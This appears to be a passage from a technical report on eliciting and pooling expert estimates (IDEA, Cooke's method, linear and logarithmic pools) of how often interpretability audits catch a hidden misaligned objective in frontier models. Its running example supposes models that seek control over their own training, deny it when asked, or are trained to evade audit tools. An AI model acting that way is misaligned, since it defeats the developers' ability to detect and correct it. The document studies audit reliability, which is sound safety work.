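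There is some evidence that this works. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperature. Combined group answers almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved both. But the reef estimates could be scored against true values soon afterwards, and nobody can score estimates of d for real hidden objectives in the same way.

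*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), written for people who run rare-disease trials, recommends a panel of 10 to 20 experts with varied views. It warns that the people most eager to take part may hold stronger opinions than the rest, and that publications and years of experience are poor guides to an expert's accuracy. A panel on whether interpretability audits will detect hidden objectives should probably include people who build interpretability tools, people who train test models to evade those tools, and people who audit models without interpretability tools.

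The organisers also have to decide when to show the experts the existing evidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest sending it before a live session, to save time. Hemming and colleagues prefer to wait until after the first round, because experts tend to anchor on any figures they have just seen. Waiting seems better for d, because few success rates for audits have been published and everyone would anchor on the same ones.

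### A sample question

The question has to specify every condition in the definition of d. The wording below is one way to do this, and its numbers are illustrative.

> Consider frontier models with a hidden misaligned objective. Each model tries, in many kinds of situation, to gain more control over its own training and use than its developer intends, and denies this when asked. A frontier model is one about as capable as the best model publicly available on 1 December 2026. Five experienced auditors spend two weeks on each model without knowing whether it has such an objective. They have its weights, activations and training data, and may use any interpretability or prompting tool published by 1 December 2026. Nobody has trained the model to evade those tools. The audit flags a model if the auditors report a hidden misaligned objective, even if they describe it wrongly. They set their threshold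 for reporting so that they would flag 5 out of every 100 similar models that have no such objective. In Part A, researchers planted the objective by fine-tuning. In Part B, the objective arose in the developer's ordinary training, and nobody intended it. For each part, how many out of every 100 such models would the audit flag? Give the lowest plausible number, then the highest, then your best estimate. Then say how confident you are, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest. Answer as if such models exist, however unlikely you think that is.

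Parts A and B differ only in where the objective came from. Part A could instead use the *AuditBench* models, which already have results, but then the two parts would also differ in the model, which would make a gap between the answers harder to interpret. The false-alarm rate f is 0.05 in both parts. The last sentence is meant to stop experts from confusing d with the probability that a model has a hidden objective.

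One condition comes from a CaML panellist, who thought deceptive AIs would evade the tools only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AIs great influence over training, such as that of their successors. An expert who imagines a model trained to evade the tools should give a much lower number than one who doesn't, so the question has to specify whether the model was trained that way. Another panellist said this will be a game of cat and mouse. The answer could then change with every new tool or model, so the question also fixes a date.

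The answer is a number out of every 100 because, according to Hemming and colleagues, experts are less likely to misread frequencies than probabilities. "Every 100" also means a long-run rate, so an expert's range should reflect uncertainty about d rather than luck in one batch of audits. Giving the lowest and highest values first makes experts consider how they could be wrong before they settle on a best estimate.

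### What discussion can remove

After the first round, the facilitator shows everyone's answers without names, so that a senior researcher's estimate carries no extra weight, and asks why they differ. Some answers will differ because experts read the question differently. Suppose one expert answers 80 for Part B and another answers 30. In discussion, they find that the second expert missed a line and counted only audits that describe the objective correctly. The second expert then privately changes 30 to 70, so most of the original gap came from different readings of what counts as a flag. Similarly, the CaML voter who was sure that some AI would evade the tools at least once could answer 95 here without changing their mind.

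Discussion can also bring out evidence that some of the experts did not know. That is a good reason to change an estimate, but a wish to agree is not. Hemming and colleagues stress that the aim is to clear up ambiguity, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, not to reach consensus. If a pessimist moves from 10 to 50 to be polite, the risk modeller gets more similar estimates but can no longer see that the panel disagrees.

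Comparing answers to Parts A and B then shows what the experts still disagree about. If two experts differ only on Part B, they disagree about whether success on planted objectives carries over. If they also differ widely on Part A, some of their dispute is about the tools and the auditors, and a developer could settle that by planting objectives and running the audits.

Part A could also be used to check the experts. Cooke's method, another elicitation protocol, tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will learn. Jiang and colleagues think such questions are hard to write for rare diseases, but planted objectives would provide plenty. An expert who answers them well deserves some trust on Part A. It is less clear how much trust that expert deserves on Part B, because someone who forecasts planted cases well could still be wrong about how much real cases differ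 from them.

### From answers to a distribution

In the second round, each expert gives a best estimate and a range, which the analyst must then turn into a distribution. Hemming and colleagues note that the protocol doesn't specify whether a best estimate is a mean, a median or a mode (the most likely value). The choice matters when the distribution is lopsided. The optimist's Beta(18, 2), for example, has a mean of 0.90 but peaks at 0.94, so an analyst who took a best estimate of 90% as the peak would fit a different curve. It is safest to show experts their fitted curves and let them object.

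The last step is to aggregate the answers, which IDEA usually does by averaging the experts' lowest values, best estimates and highest values separately. In the running example, averaging the two means and the ends of the two 90% ranges gives a best estimate of 0.5 and a range of about 0.40 to 0.60. Each expert thinks there is only about one chance in a thousand that d lies in that range. Jiang and colleagues also offer the alternative of fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and averaging the distributions, which may perform better.

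## Averaging the experts' distributions: the linear pool

The linear pool averages the experts' whole distributions. At each possible value of d, the modeller multiplies each expert's density by that expert's weight and adds up the results:

pooled density at x = w₁ × (expert 1's density at x) + … + wₙ × (expert n's density at x)

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the rule to Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace.

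The linear pool averages the experts' distributions, whereas IDEA usually averages the ends of their ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging the ends a "rather severe mistake". If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, it gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report how this kind of averaging performed in 33 studies that included questions with known answers. In 18 of them, the answers fell outside the averaged ranges so often, or so unevenly within them, that a standard test would reject the ranges as inaccurate. For the optimist and the pessimist, averaging the ends gives a range of 0.40 to 0.60, while the linear pool gives a 90% range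 of 0.03 to 0.97.

### What averaging preserves

The mean of a linear pool is the weighted average of the experts' means, which is convenient for a risk model. If p is fixed, the pooled value of p(1−d), the chance that a model has a hidden objective and the audit misses it, is the weighted average of the values the experts would get separately.

A linear pool also gives an event the same probability however finely the modeller divides the other possibilities. Suppose one modeller asks experts for the probabilities that an audit flags or passes a model with a hidden objective, and another splits the flags into those that describe the objective correctly and those that don't. Both get the same pooled probability of a pass, because it depends only on the probabilities that the experts give to a pass. Dietrich and List give a weather example, in which adding hail to the list of possibilities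 can't change the pooled probability of snow. When there are more than two possibilities, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also keep the experts' distribution unchanged when they all agree.

The drawback is that each expert must have the same weight for every event. If a modeller trusts the optimist more about flags and the pessimist more about passes, and gives the favoured expert a weight of 0.7 each time, the probability of a flag is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. The probability of a pass is also 0.66, so the two add up to 1.32 instead of 1.

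Averaging can also create a correlation that no expert believes in. Suppose the developer monitors the model after release. The optimist thinks this monitoring has a 20% chance of missing the objective, and the pessimist thinks the chance is 80%. Both think the audit and the monitoring fail independently. The optimist puts the chance that both fail at 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and the pessimist puts it at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The average is 37%. A modeller who pools each safeguard separately and multiplies the results gets only 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

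The 37% is the better answer, because someone who doesn't know which expert is right should expect the safeguards to succeed or fail together. Murray and colleagues build this into their risk models by picking one expert at random, with equal chances, for each simulation run and taking every input from that expert.

### The pool of the optimist and the pessimist

With equal weights, the pool of Beta(18, 2) and Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. It has two peaks, near 0.06 and 0.94, and the density at either peak is about 2,800 times the density at 0.5. Only about 1% of the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

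The median is also 0.5, but a small change in the weights can move it a lot because so little probability lies near it. Raising the optimist's weight from 50% to 51% moves the median to about 0.73 but the mean only to 0.508.

The pool's variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts:

variance = weighted average of the experts' own variances + weighted average of (expert's mean − pooled mean)²

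Each expert's own variance is about 0.004. Each expert's mean is 0.4 from the pooled mean, so the second part of the pool's variance is 0.4², or 0.16. Disagreement between the experts therefore accounts for about 97% of the total. If both experts became certain of their own means, the pool's standard deviation would fall only from 0.405 to 0.400. Research could remove most of the modeller's uncertainty by showing which camp is right, but not by making each camp surer of its own estimate.

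The linear pool's mean of 0.5 is the chance that a single audit catches a hidden objective, as judged by someone who thinks each expert equally likely to be right. A common complaint is that neither expert believes this value, which is true, but the mean is not meant as an estimate of d. Reporting the mean alone is a mistake because the full pool still has both peaks and almost nothing between them.

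Later steps in the calculation can easily lose the peaks. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, use a linear pool for a similar problem, estimating how well security controls block attacks. They fit a beta distribution to each expert's answers and average the curves. They note that the result is not a beta distribution, so the disagreement is "preserved rather than averaged away". But they carry forward only one number, the lowest of several means and medians, which they consider adequate for ranking which repairs to make first. In the running example, with equal weights, that number would be 0.5, and the rest of the risk model would not reflect the disagreement.

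Replacing the pool with a single beta distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation would also distort it. The result would be roughly Beta(0.26, 0.26), which has about 16% of its probability between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 1% for the pool. It also peaks at exactly 0 and 1. A modeller who uses simulation can avoid this by drawing from the two original distributions.

### Whether the pool is too cautious

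Statisticians have found another fault in linear pools, which are usually not calibrated even when the forecasts they average are. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen.

Suppose two forecasters predict whether an audit will succeed on each of many test models, and audits succeed on half of them. Each forecaster looks at a different clue, and each clue points the right way 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both forecasters are calibrated if they answer 80% when their clue is favourable and 20% when it is not. When both clues are favourable, the average forecast is 80%. This is too cautious, because two independent clues that agree are stronger evidence than one, and the audit succeeds in 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of these cases.

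Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated in some special cases. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) extended this to whole distributions. The proof uses the percentile at which the true value falls in each forecast. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. The true value's percentile in the pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the experts' distributions, and this average varies less than the experts' percentiles do unless they are perfectly correlated. The true values therefore fall near the middle of the pool too often, which means the pool's ranges are too wide.

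One remedy is to push the average towards the nearer extreme, 0 or 1. Satopää and his co-authors modelled how far to push it and found that this depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both forecasters in the example had looked at the same clue, 80% would have been right without any push.

The result assumes that the experts are calibrated, and the optimist and the pessimist almost certainly are not both calibrated. Whether d is above or below one half, one of them gave that outcome a probability of only about 1 in 26,000. Two calibrated experts could therefore disagree like this on at most about one question in 13,000. It is much more likely that at least one of them is overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan think the pool's extra width helps explain why linear pools work well in practice, since the distributions that go into them are often too narrow.

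The two experts, unlike the forecasters in the example, have also mostly read the same research, so combining their views doesn't combine two separate pieces of evidence. And a mean of 0.5 is equally far from both extremes, so there is no obvious direction in which to push it.

A similar distinction answers an objection from geology. In *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012) object to the linear pool's multiple peaks. They note that its formula describes picking one of several populations at random and then drawing from it, whereas geologists usually have several pieces of partial information about the same rock. In their simulations, the linear pool predicted worst and the logarithmic pool best. That is a good reason not to use the linear pool to combine a core sample with a seismic survey. But the optimist and the pessimist give rival readings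 of the same evidence, and they cannot both be right, so picking one of them at random reasonably describes the modeller's position.

Excess caution could still be a problem within a camp. If several optimists are calibrated and each relies on different evidence, the average of their distributions will be wider than it should be.

### Choosing the weights

Murray and colleagues use equal weights, the usual choice. Equal weights are simple and don't require judging the experts, but they give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) compares ways of combining answers from panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when the panel included unreliable ones. Shaffer and Voicu also try weighting experts by how they rate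 their own expertise, although they admit that multiplying by such ratings is not mathematically valid.

Cooke's method weights experts by their answers to seed questions. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every answer. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. The accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these proportions by at least as much. A second score, for informativeness, is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

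Performance weighting has a good record. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the pools on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49. Equal weights had a somewhat higher average accuracy score, 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights scored higher on the product of accuracy and informativeness because they gave narrower distributions. Roger Cooke invented the method, and these comparisons use its own scores. Colson and Cooke also cite a simpler measure from Eggstaff and colleagues. In 74% of predictions on questions left out of the weighting, the true value was closer to the median of the performance-weighted pool than to that of the equal-weighted pool.

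The answers to seed questions about planted objectives are likely to be correlated. If all the test models come from one base model, as in *AuditBench*, and that base model happens to be easy to audit, the success rates will all be high. A pessimist who is usually well calibrated could get a terrible score because of this one surprise. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, ran simulations in which the standard score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 correlated seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Corrected scores removed most of the excess rejections in the simulations.

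Cooke's method can also give one expert nearly all the weight. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. If the optimist's combined score were 100 times the pessimist's, the pooled mean would be 0.89 and the pessimist's peak would almost vanish. But if both experts predicted planted cases equally well, the method would give them similar weights and would not resolve their dispute about real cases.

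### Who is on the panel

The choice of panel can matter as much as the choice of weighting rule. Suppose nine panel members hold the optimist's distribution and one holds the pessimist's. With equal weights, the mean is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The miss probability falls from 0.5 to 0.18 without any new evidence about audits. With nine pessimists and one optimist, it would be 0.82.

A panel could easily become lopsided by accident, for example if its members all came from one company or research programme. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were concerned about a shortage of people who know both AI development and risk, so organisers may have to take whoever is available.

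Nine optimists may also have much less than nine people's worth of evidence. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that experts whose opinions depend on one another are worth the same as some smaller or equal number of independent experts. For example, if the errors of every pair of optimists have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their nine estimates is only about as precise as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The linear pool doesn't account for this unless the modeller adjusts the weights.

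The modeller could instead give each camp half the weight and divide it among the camp's members, which brings the mean back to 0.5 however many optimists attend. But someone then has to decide what counts as a camp, and the surveys show little sign of a clean split. One modeller might put all the pessimists together, while another might separate those who think the tools are too noisy from those who doubt that success on planted objectives carries over. If the pessimists are split into two camps that both hold the pessimist's distribution, and all three camps get equal weight, the mean drops to 0.37.

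| Panel and weights | Total weight on optimists | Mean of d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimist and one pessimist, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Nine optimists and one pessimist, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Nine optimists and one pessimist, half the weight to each camp | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| One camp of optimists and two of pessimists, equal weight to each camp | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
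| One optimist and one pessimist, weights of 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

Dietrich and List distinguish between a procedural reason for using a pooling rule, that it represents the group's opinions fairly, and an epistemic reason, that it follows the evidence. They think linear pooling can be justified procedurally but not epistemically. A mean of 0.82 may fairly summarise the beliefs of a panel of nine optimists and one pessimist but still be a poor guide to d if the organisers happened to invite mostly optimists.

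Whichever rule the modeller prefers, it is best to fix the panel and the weights before anyone sees the answers, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the rule that gives a welcome result. In the running example, the mean is 0.1 + 0.8w, where w is the total weight on optimists, so each extra 10 percentage points of weight on them raises the mean by 0.08. If the modeller publishes this formula with the chosen weights, readers who think the panel was lopsided can substitute their own w.

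## Multiplying the experts' distributions: the logarithmic pool

The linear pool keeps both camps' peaks and puts almost nothing between them. A modeller who multiplies the experts' densities gets the reverse, a single peak in a region that both experts consider very unlikely. The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean of the experts' distributions, rescaled so that the total probability is 1:

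pooled density at x = (expert 1's density at x)^w₁ × … × (expert n's density at x)^wₙ ÷ Z

The weights are again non-negative and sum to 1, and Z is the area under the product before rescaling. For two experts with equal weights, the modeller multiplies the two densities at each value of d, takes the square root and divides by Z. The pool is called logarithmic because the logarithm of the pooled density is, apart from a constant, the weighted average of the logarithms of the experts' densities.

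### The pool of two beta distributions

The logarithmic pool of beta distributions is another beta distribution, which makes it easy to calculate. Apart from constants, raising the beta density x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1) to the power w multiplies both exponents by w, and multiplying two such terms adds their exponents. The exponent of x in the pool is therefore

w₁(a₁−1) + w₂(a₂−1) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ − 1

because the weights sum to 1. The same steps work for 1−x, so the pool is Beta(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, w₁b₁ + w₂b₂). Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, give the general version for any number of experts.

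With equal weights, the pool of the optimist's Beta(18, 2) and the pessimist's Beta(2, 18) is Beta(10, 10), which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.11. About 93% of its probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a range to which each expert assigns about 1%.

The logarithmic pool has the same mean as the linear pool, whatever the weights. If the optimist has weight w, the logarithmic pool is Beta(2 + 16w, 18 − 16w), and both pools have mean 0.1 + 0.8w. A risk model that uses only the mean of d will therefore give the same answer with either pool. The answers differ when d enters the calculation more than once. With equal weights, the chance that the same audit misses hidden objectives in both of two models is 41% under the linear pool and 26% under the logarithmic pool, close to the 25% for someone who is sure that d is 0.5.

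### Why multiplication favours the middle

The densities at three values of d show where the new peak comes from:

| Value of d | Optimist | Pessimist | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.9 | 0.0004 |

Moving from 0.9, the optimist's mean, to 0.5 lowers the optimist's density by a factor of about 4,400. It raises the pessimist's density by a factor of about 420 billion, because the pessimist considers 0.5 very unlikely but 0.9 almost impossible. The product of the two densities rises by a factor of about 97 million, and its square root by about 9,800. The pooled density is highest at 0.5 because each expert rejects 0.5 far less strongly than the value the other favours.

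Adding the densities has no such effect, because a tiny number barely changes a sum but can make a product tiny. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear pool to a logical "or" and the logarithmic pool to a logical "and". A value of d is plausible under the linear pool if either expert finds it plausible, but under the logarithmic pool only if both do, at least relative to the alternatives.

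No choice of weights would have kept both peaks. Like any beta distribution whose a and b are at least 1, both experts' distributions are log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Carvalho and colleagues prove that the logarithmic pool of log-concave distributions is also log-concave, and a log-concave distribution can't have two separate peaks.

The finished pool also doesn't show whether the experts disagreed. Two moderates who both held Beta(10, 10) would produce exactly the same pool as the optimist and the pessimist. Only Z would differ, because it is 1 when the experts agree completely, as the moderates do, and smaller when they don't. For the optimist and the pessimist it is 0.00037, so rescaling multiplies the geometric mean by about 2,700. A modeller who uses this pool should report Z with it, because a value that small means that almost all of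 the pooled probability comes from rescaling a region where the experts' distributions barely overlap.

### Narrow distributions dominate

The beta formula also shows how much influence each expert has. Write m for an expert's mean. Since a = (a+b) × m, the mean of the pool is

pooled mean = [w₁(a₁+b₁)m₁ + w₂(a₂+b₂)m₂] ÷ [w₁(a₁+b₁) + w₂(a₂+b₂)]

Each expert's mean counts in proportion to the expert's weight times a+b. For a given mean, a larger a+b makes a distribution narrower, so an expert who claims more certainty gets more influence, even if the modeller weights everyone equally. The optimist and the pessimist in the running example have equal influence only because a+b is 20 for both.

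Suppose a much surer pessimist, with Beta(2, 98), replaces the original one, so that the pessimist's mean is 0.02 and a+b is 100. The logarithmic pool becomes Beta(10, 50), with a mean of 0.17, while the linear pool's mean is 0.46. Part of the drop in the logarithmic pool's mean comes from the pessimist's lower mean, but most of it comes from the extra certainty. A pessimist with the original mean of 0.1 and the same a+b of 100, Beta(10, 90), would lower the logarithmic pool's mean to 0.23 and leave the linear pool's at 0.5.

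Carvalho and colleagues describe three experts with means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a+b values of 224, 24 and about 1.8. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool has a mean of 0.14, and the third expert has almost no effect on it.

This is reasonable if narrow distributions reflect better evidence. In another of their examples, four experts estimate the probability that a unit survives, with means from 0.70 to 0.95. The most certain expert also has the highest mean, so the logarithmic pool's mean is 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a simple average. In the test that followed, 9 of 10 trials succeeded, which matches the logarithmic pool's mean, but ten trials are too few to tell whether 0.90 is more accurate than 0.84.

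Narrow distributions can just as well come from overconfidence, which Gneiting and Ranjan describe as common. A logarithmic pool then gives the most influence to the experts who most overstate what they know. An expert who wants to sway the result can do so by claiming more certainty. The modeller can offset this by adjusting the weights. With the Beta(2, 98) pessimist, a weight of 5/6 on the optimist would give both experts equal influence on the mean. But the modeller is then ignoring how certain the experts say they are, which the linear pool's mean does without any adjustment.

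### The veto

Any expert can veto a value of d by giving it zero density, because the product at that value is then zero whatever the other experts think. Suppose a pessimist believes that no current audit could detect more than 30% of hidden objectives, and treats every value from 0 to 0.3 as equally likely. Even if the pessimist has a weight of only 1% and the optimist 99%, the logarithmic pool gives no probability to values above 0.3. Its mean is about 0.28, compared with 0.89 for the linear pool with the same weights.

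If the optimist in turn ruled out everything below 0.7, the two experts would share no possible value. The product would be zero everywhere, so Z would be zero and the pool undefined. Allard and colleagues call this a deadlock and suggest keeping probabilities within limits such as 0.001 and 0.999. Some software returns 0.5 when one source gives a probability of 0 and another gives 1. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that this convention comes from the programmer, not the rule.

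An analyst can accidentally create a veto. An expert who gives 0.02 and 0.3 as the lowest and highest plausible values probably doesn't mean that 0.31 is impossible. But if the analyst fits a triangular distribution that ends at those two values, the logarithmic pool will give 0.31 a density of zero.

Beta distributions avoid an outright veto because their density is above zero everywhere between 0 and 1. But Carvalho and colleagues warn that a very concentrated distribution can have a density so close to zero in places that the effect is nearly the same. In the running example, the pool's single peak depends on the pessimist's density of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 0.9. That number comes only from the shape of the fitted curve, not from any expert's choice.

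The logarithmic pool is sensitive to small changes in the tails of the experts' distributions. Suppose the modeller allows a 1% chance that each expert's distribution is useless, and so mixes 99% of it with 1% of the flat Beta(1, 1). Neither expert would be likely to notice the change. The probability of a value between 0.3 and 0.7 rises from 1.0% to 1.4% in the linear pool, but falls from 93% to about 8% in the logarithmic pool, where both peaks come back. When experts are this far apart, the logarithmic pool depends mainly on how close to impossible each considers the other's view, which elicitation hardly measures.

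### Two directions of distance

Each pool is the distribution closest to the experts' distributions, under a different definition of closeness. Both definitions use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over values x drawn from p, where p(x) and q(x) are the two densities. It is zero when p and q are the same. It is not symmetric, because the average weights values by their probability under p, not q.

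The linear pool is the distribution that minimizes

w₁ × KL(expert 1‖pool) + … + wₙ × KL(expert n‖pool)

and the logarithmic pool is the one that minimizes

w₁ × KL(pool‖expert 1) + … + wₙ × KL(pool‖expert n)

*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* presents the choice between them as a choice of scoring system.

In the linear pool's version, the average weights values by how likely each expert considers them, so the penalty is large if an expert expects d to be near 0.9 and the pool has almost no density there. The pool can avoid large penalties only by covering every expert's peak. Also covering values that one expert finds absurd adds little to the penalty, because that expert's distribution gives them almost no weight.

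The logarithmic pool's version averages over values to which the pool gives high probability, so the penalty is large wherever the pool has probability and an expert has almost none. A peak at 0.9 would be heavily penalised because the pessimist gives that value almost no probability, and a peak at 0.1 would be heavily penalised because of the optimist. The pool therefore concentrates on values to which both experts give some probability, even if it is small. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) observes that linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while logarithmic pooling emphasises consensus.

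In the running example, the average divergences for the two experts are:

| | From expert to pool | From pool to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.7 | 18.8 |
| Logarithmic pool | 11.6 | 7.9 |

The 0.7 is the logarithm of 2. The linear pool's density is at least half of each expert's at every value of d, so a modeller who uses it loses at most a factor of two compared with picking the right expert. The logarithmic pool has no such limit. Its density is about 8,000 times lower than the linear pool's if d turns out to be 0.9, and about 2,700 times higher if d turns out to be 0.5.

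Razafindralambo and colleagues show that, at every value, the logarithm of either pool's density is at least as high as the average of the logarithms of the experts' densities, so neither pool scores worse than the experts do on average. This guarantee is weak when one expert is certain to score terribly, because that expert's score pulls down the average.

### Pooling single probabilities

Much of the argument about multiplying opinions concerns single probabilities rather than distributions for d. Each expert gives one probability for a yes-or-no event, such as an audit flagging a particular model with a hidden objective. The modeller converts the probabilities to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. Allard and colleagues show that this is the same as applying the logarithmic pool to the probabilities of yes and no.

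Suppose one expert gives an audit a 0.999 chance of flagging the model and another gives it 0.1. Their odds are 999 to 1 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of these is the square root of 111, or about 10.5 to 1. The pooled probability of a flag is therefore about 0.91, which leaves a 9% chance of a miss. Averaging the two probabilities gives a 45% chance of a miss. If the first expert had said 0.9999, the pooled chance of a miss would have been about 3%, while the average would have stayed at about 45%.

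Pooling the experts' odds can give a different answer from pooling their distributions, because a single probability doesn't show how sure an expert is of d. The optimist's distribution has a mean of 0.9, and the pessimist's, Beta(2, 98), has a mean of 0.02. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 0.30, while the logarithmic pool of their distributions has a mean of 0.17 and the linear pool has a mean of 0.46. If a report describes its method only as "geometric", readers can't tell whether the answer is 0.30 or 0.17.

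Pooling odds can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that argues for the linear pool, gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives every event a probability of 32.5%, so the total is 97.5%.

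One of the post's readers suggested rescaling the results to total 100%. The author objected that the answer about one event would then depend on which other events the experts had been asked about. The same problem would arise with audits. Suppose the optimist gives a 10% chance of a pass, 80% of a flag that describes the objective correctly and 10% of a flag that doesn't, while the pessimist gives 90%, 5% and 5%. The logarithmic pool then gives a 53% chance of a pass. It would give 50% if the modeller had treated both kinds of flag as a single outcome.

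### The case for multiplying and the replies

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds argue that averaging probabilities throws away information in extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an audit a 10% chance of missing a hidden objective, and an insider who knows the model well gives it 1 in 1,000. The average is about 5%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the average would still be about 5%, although the insider would need much stronger evidence for that forecast. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

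Supporters of the logarithmic pool also have evidence from forecasting. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a method that combines forecasts on the log-odds scale and can push the result towards 0 or 1. The method did better than several widely used alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. Readers who replied to *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that averaging log odds also beats averaging probabilities on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

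One of those readers ran a simulation that may explain why. Each simulated expert watched the same stream of evidence but stopped at a random time. Those who watched longer tended to make more extreme forecasts, so a rule that gave more weight to extreme forecasts also gave more weight to better-informed experts. Averaging log odds did better across a wide range of settings.

The linear pool can also forecast well. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether pairs of weaker language models could match a stronger one at forecasting. They learned the weights from earlier questions and did not require them to sum to 1. In 11 of 16 groups of models, a linearly pooled pair of weaker models did at least as well as the group's best model.

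Critics of the geometric mean reply that an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives each of the roughly one million possible sequences the same tiny probability. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The 10% is less extreme, but only the second expert claims to know something remarkable. The post also notes that log odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable source can shift their average by any amount, while no single source can shift the average of many probabilities very far.

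Another exchange under the post shows that the right way to pool forecasts depends on more than the numbers. One reader imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. Averaging gives about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a good buy. A second reader imagined ten people forecasting whether someone will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine estimate the chance at about 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers 1 in 10. The ten forecasts are the same in both examples, but in the second it would be a mistake to let the nine outvote the tenth.

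The forecasting record is therefore weak evidence about d. The geopolitical forecasters answered many questions that were later resolved, and some of them probably knew things that others didn't. The optimist and the pessimist have mostly read the same research, so a more extreme view of d doesn't indicate that an expert has read more of that research.

### Noisy readings or rival accounts

The arguments for averaging and for the geometric rule make different assumptions about why experts disagree. Tammet and colleagues say averaging is right when one of several alternative cases applies and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* likewise justifies averaging on the grounds that one expert is roughly correct and the others add nothing useful. The geometric rule suits experts who all look at the same thing and read it with some error. Tammet and colleagues prove that this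 rule is exact under certain conditions, such as when both experts repeat the same evidence.

The logarithmic pool also exactly averages two samples of equal size. Tammet and colleagues describe two test runs in which a model fails 12 of 20 tasks and then 18 of 20. If an analyst starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the logarithmic pool of the two resulting distributions is the same distribution the analyst would have reached after seeing 15 failures in 20.

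The running example has the same form, since the optimist's distribution corresponds to 17 detections and one miss, and the pessimist's to one detection and 17 misses. Their logarithmic pool corresponds to nine of each. But if a single value of d lay behind both samples, the chance of getting these two results would be at most about 1 in 210 million, at d = 0.5. The experts formed their views by judgement rather than by counting, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows how poorly their views fit the idea of two slightly noisy readings.

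If a modeller believes that both experts are noisy and far too sure of themselves, it makes sense to widen their distributions before pooling. Dividing each expert's a and b by five changes the pool from Beta(10, 10) to Beta(2, 2). The mean is still 0.5, but only 57% of the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A modeller who uses Beta(10, 10) accepts both experts' stated certainty while assuming that both are badly wrong.

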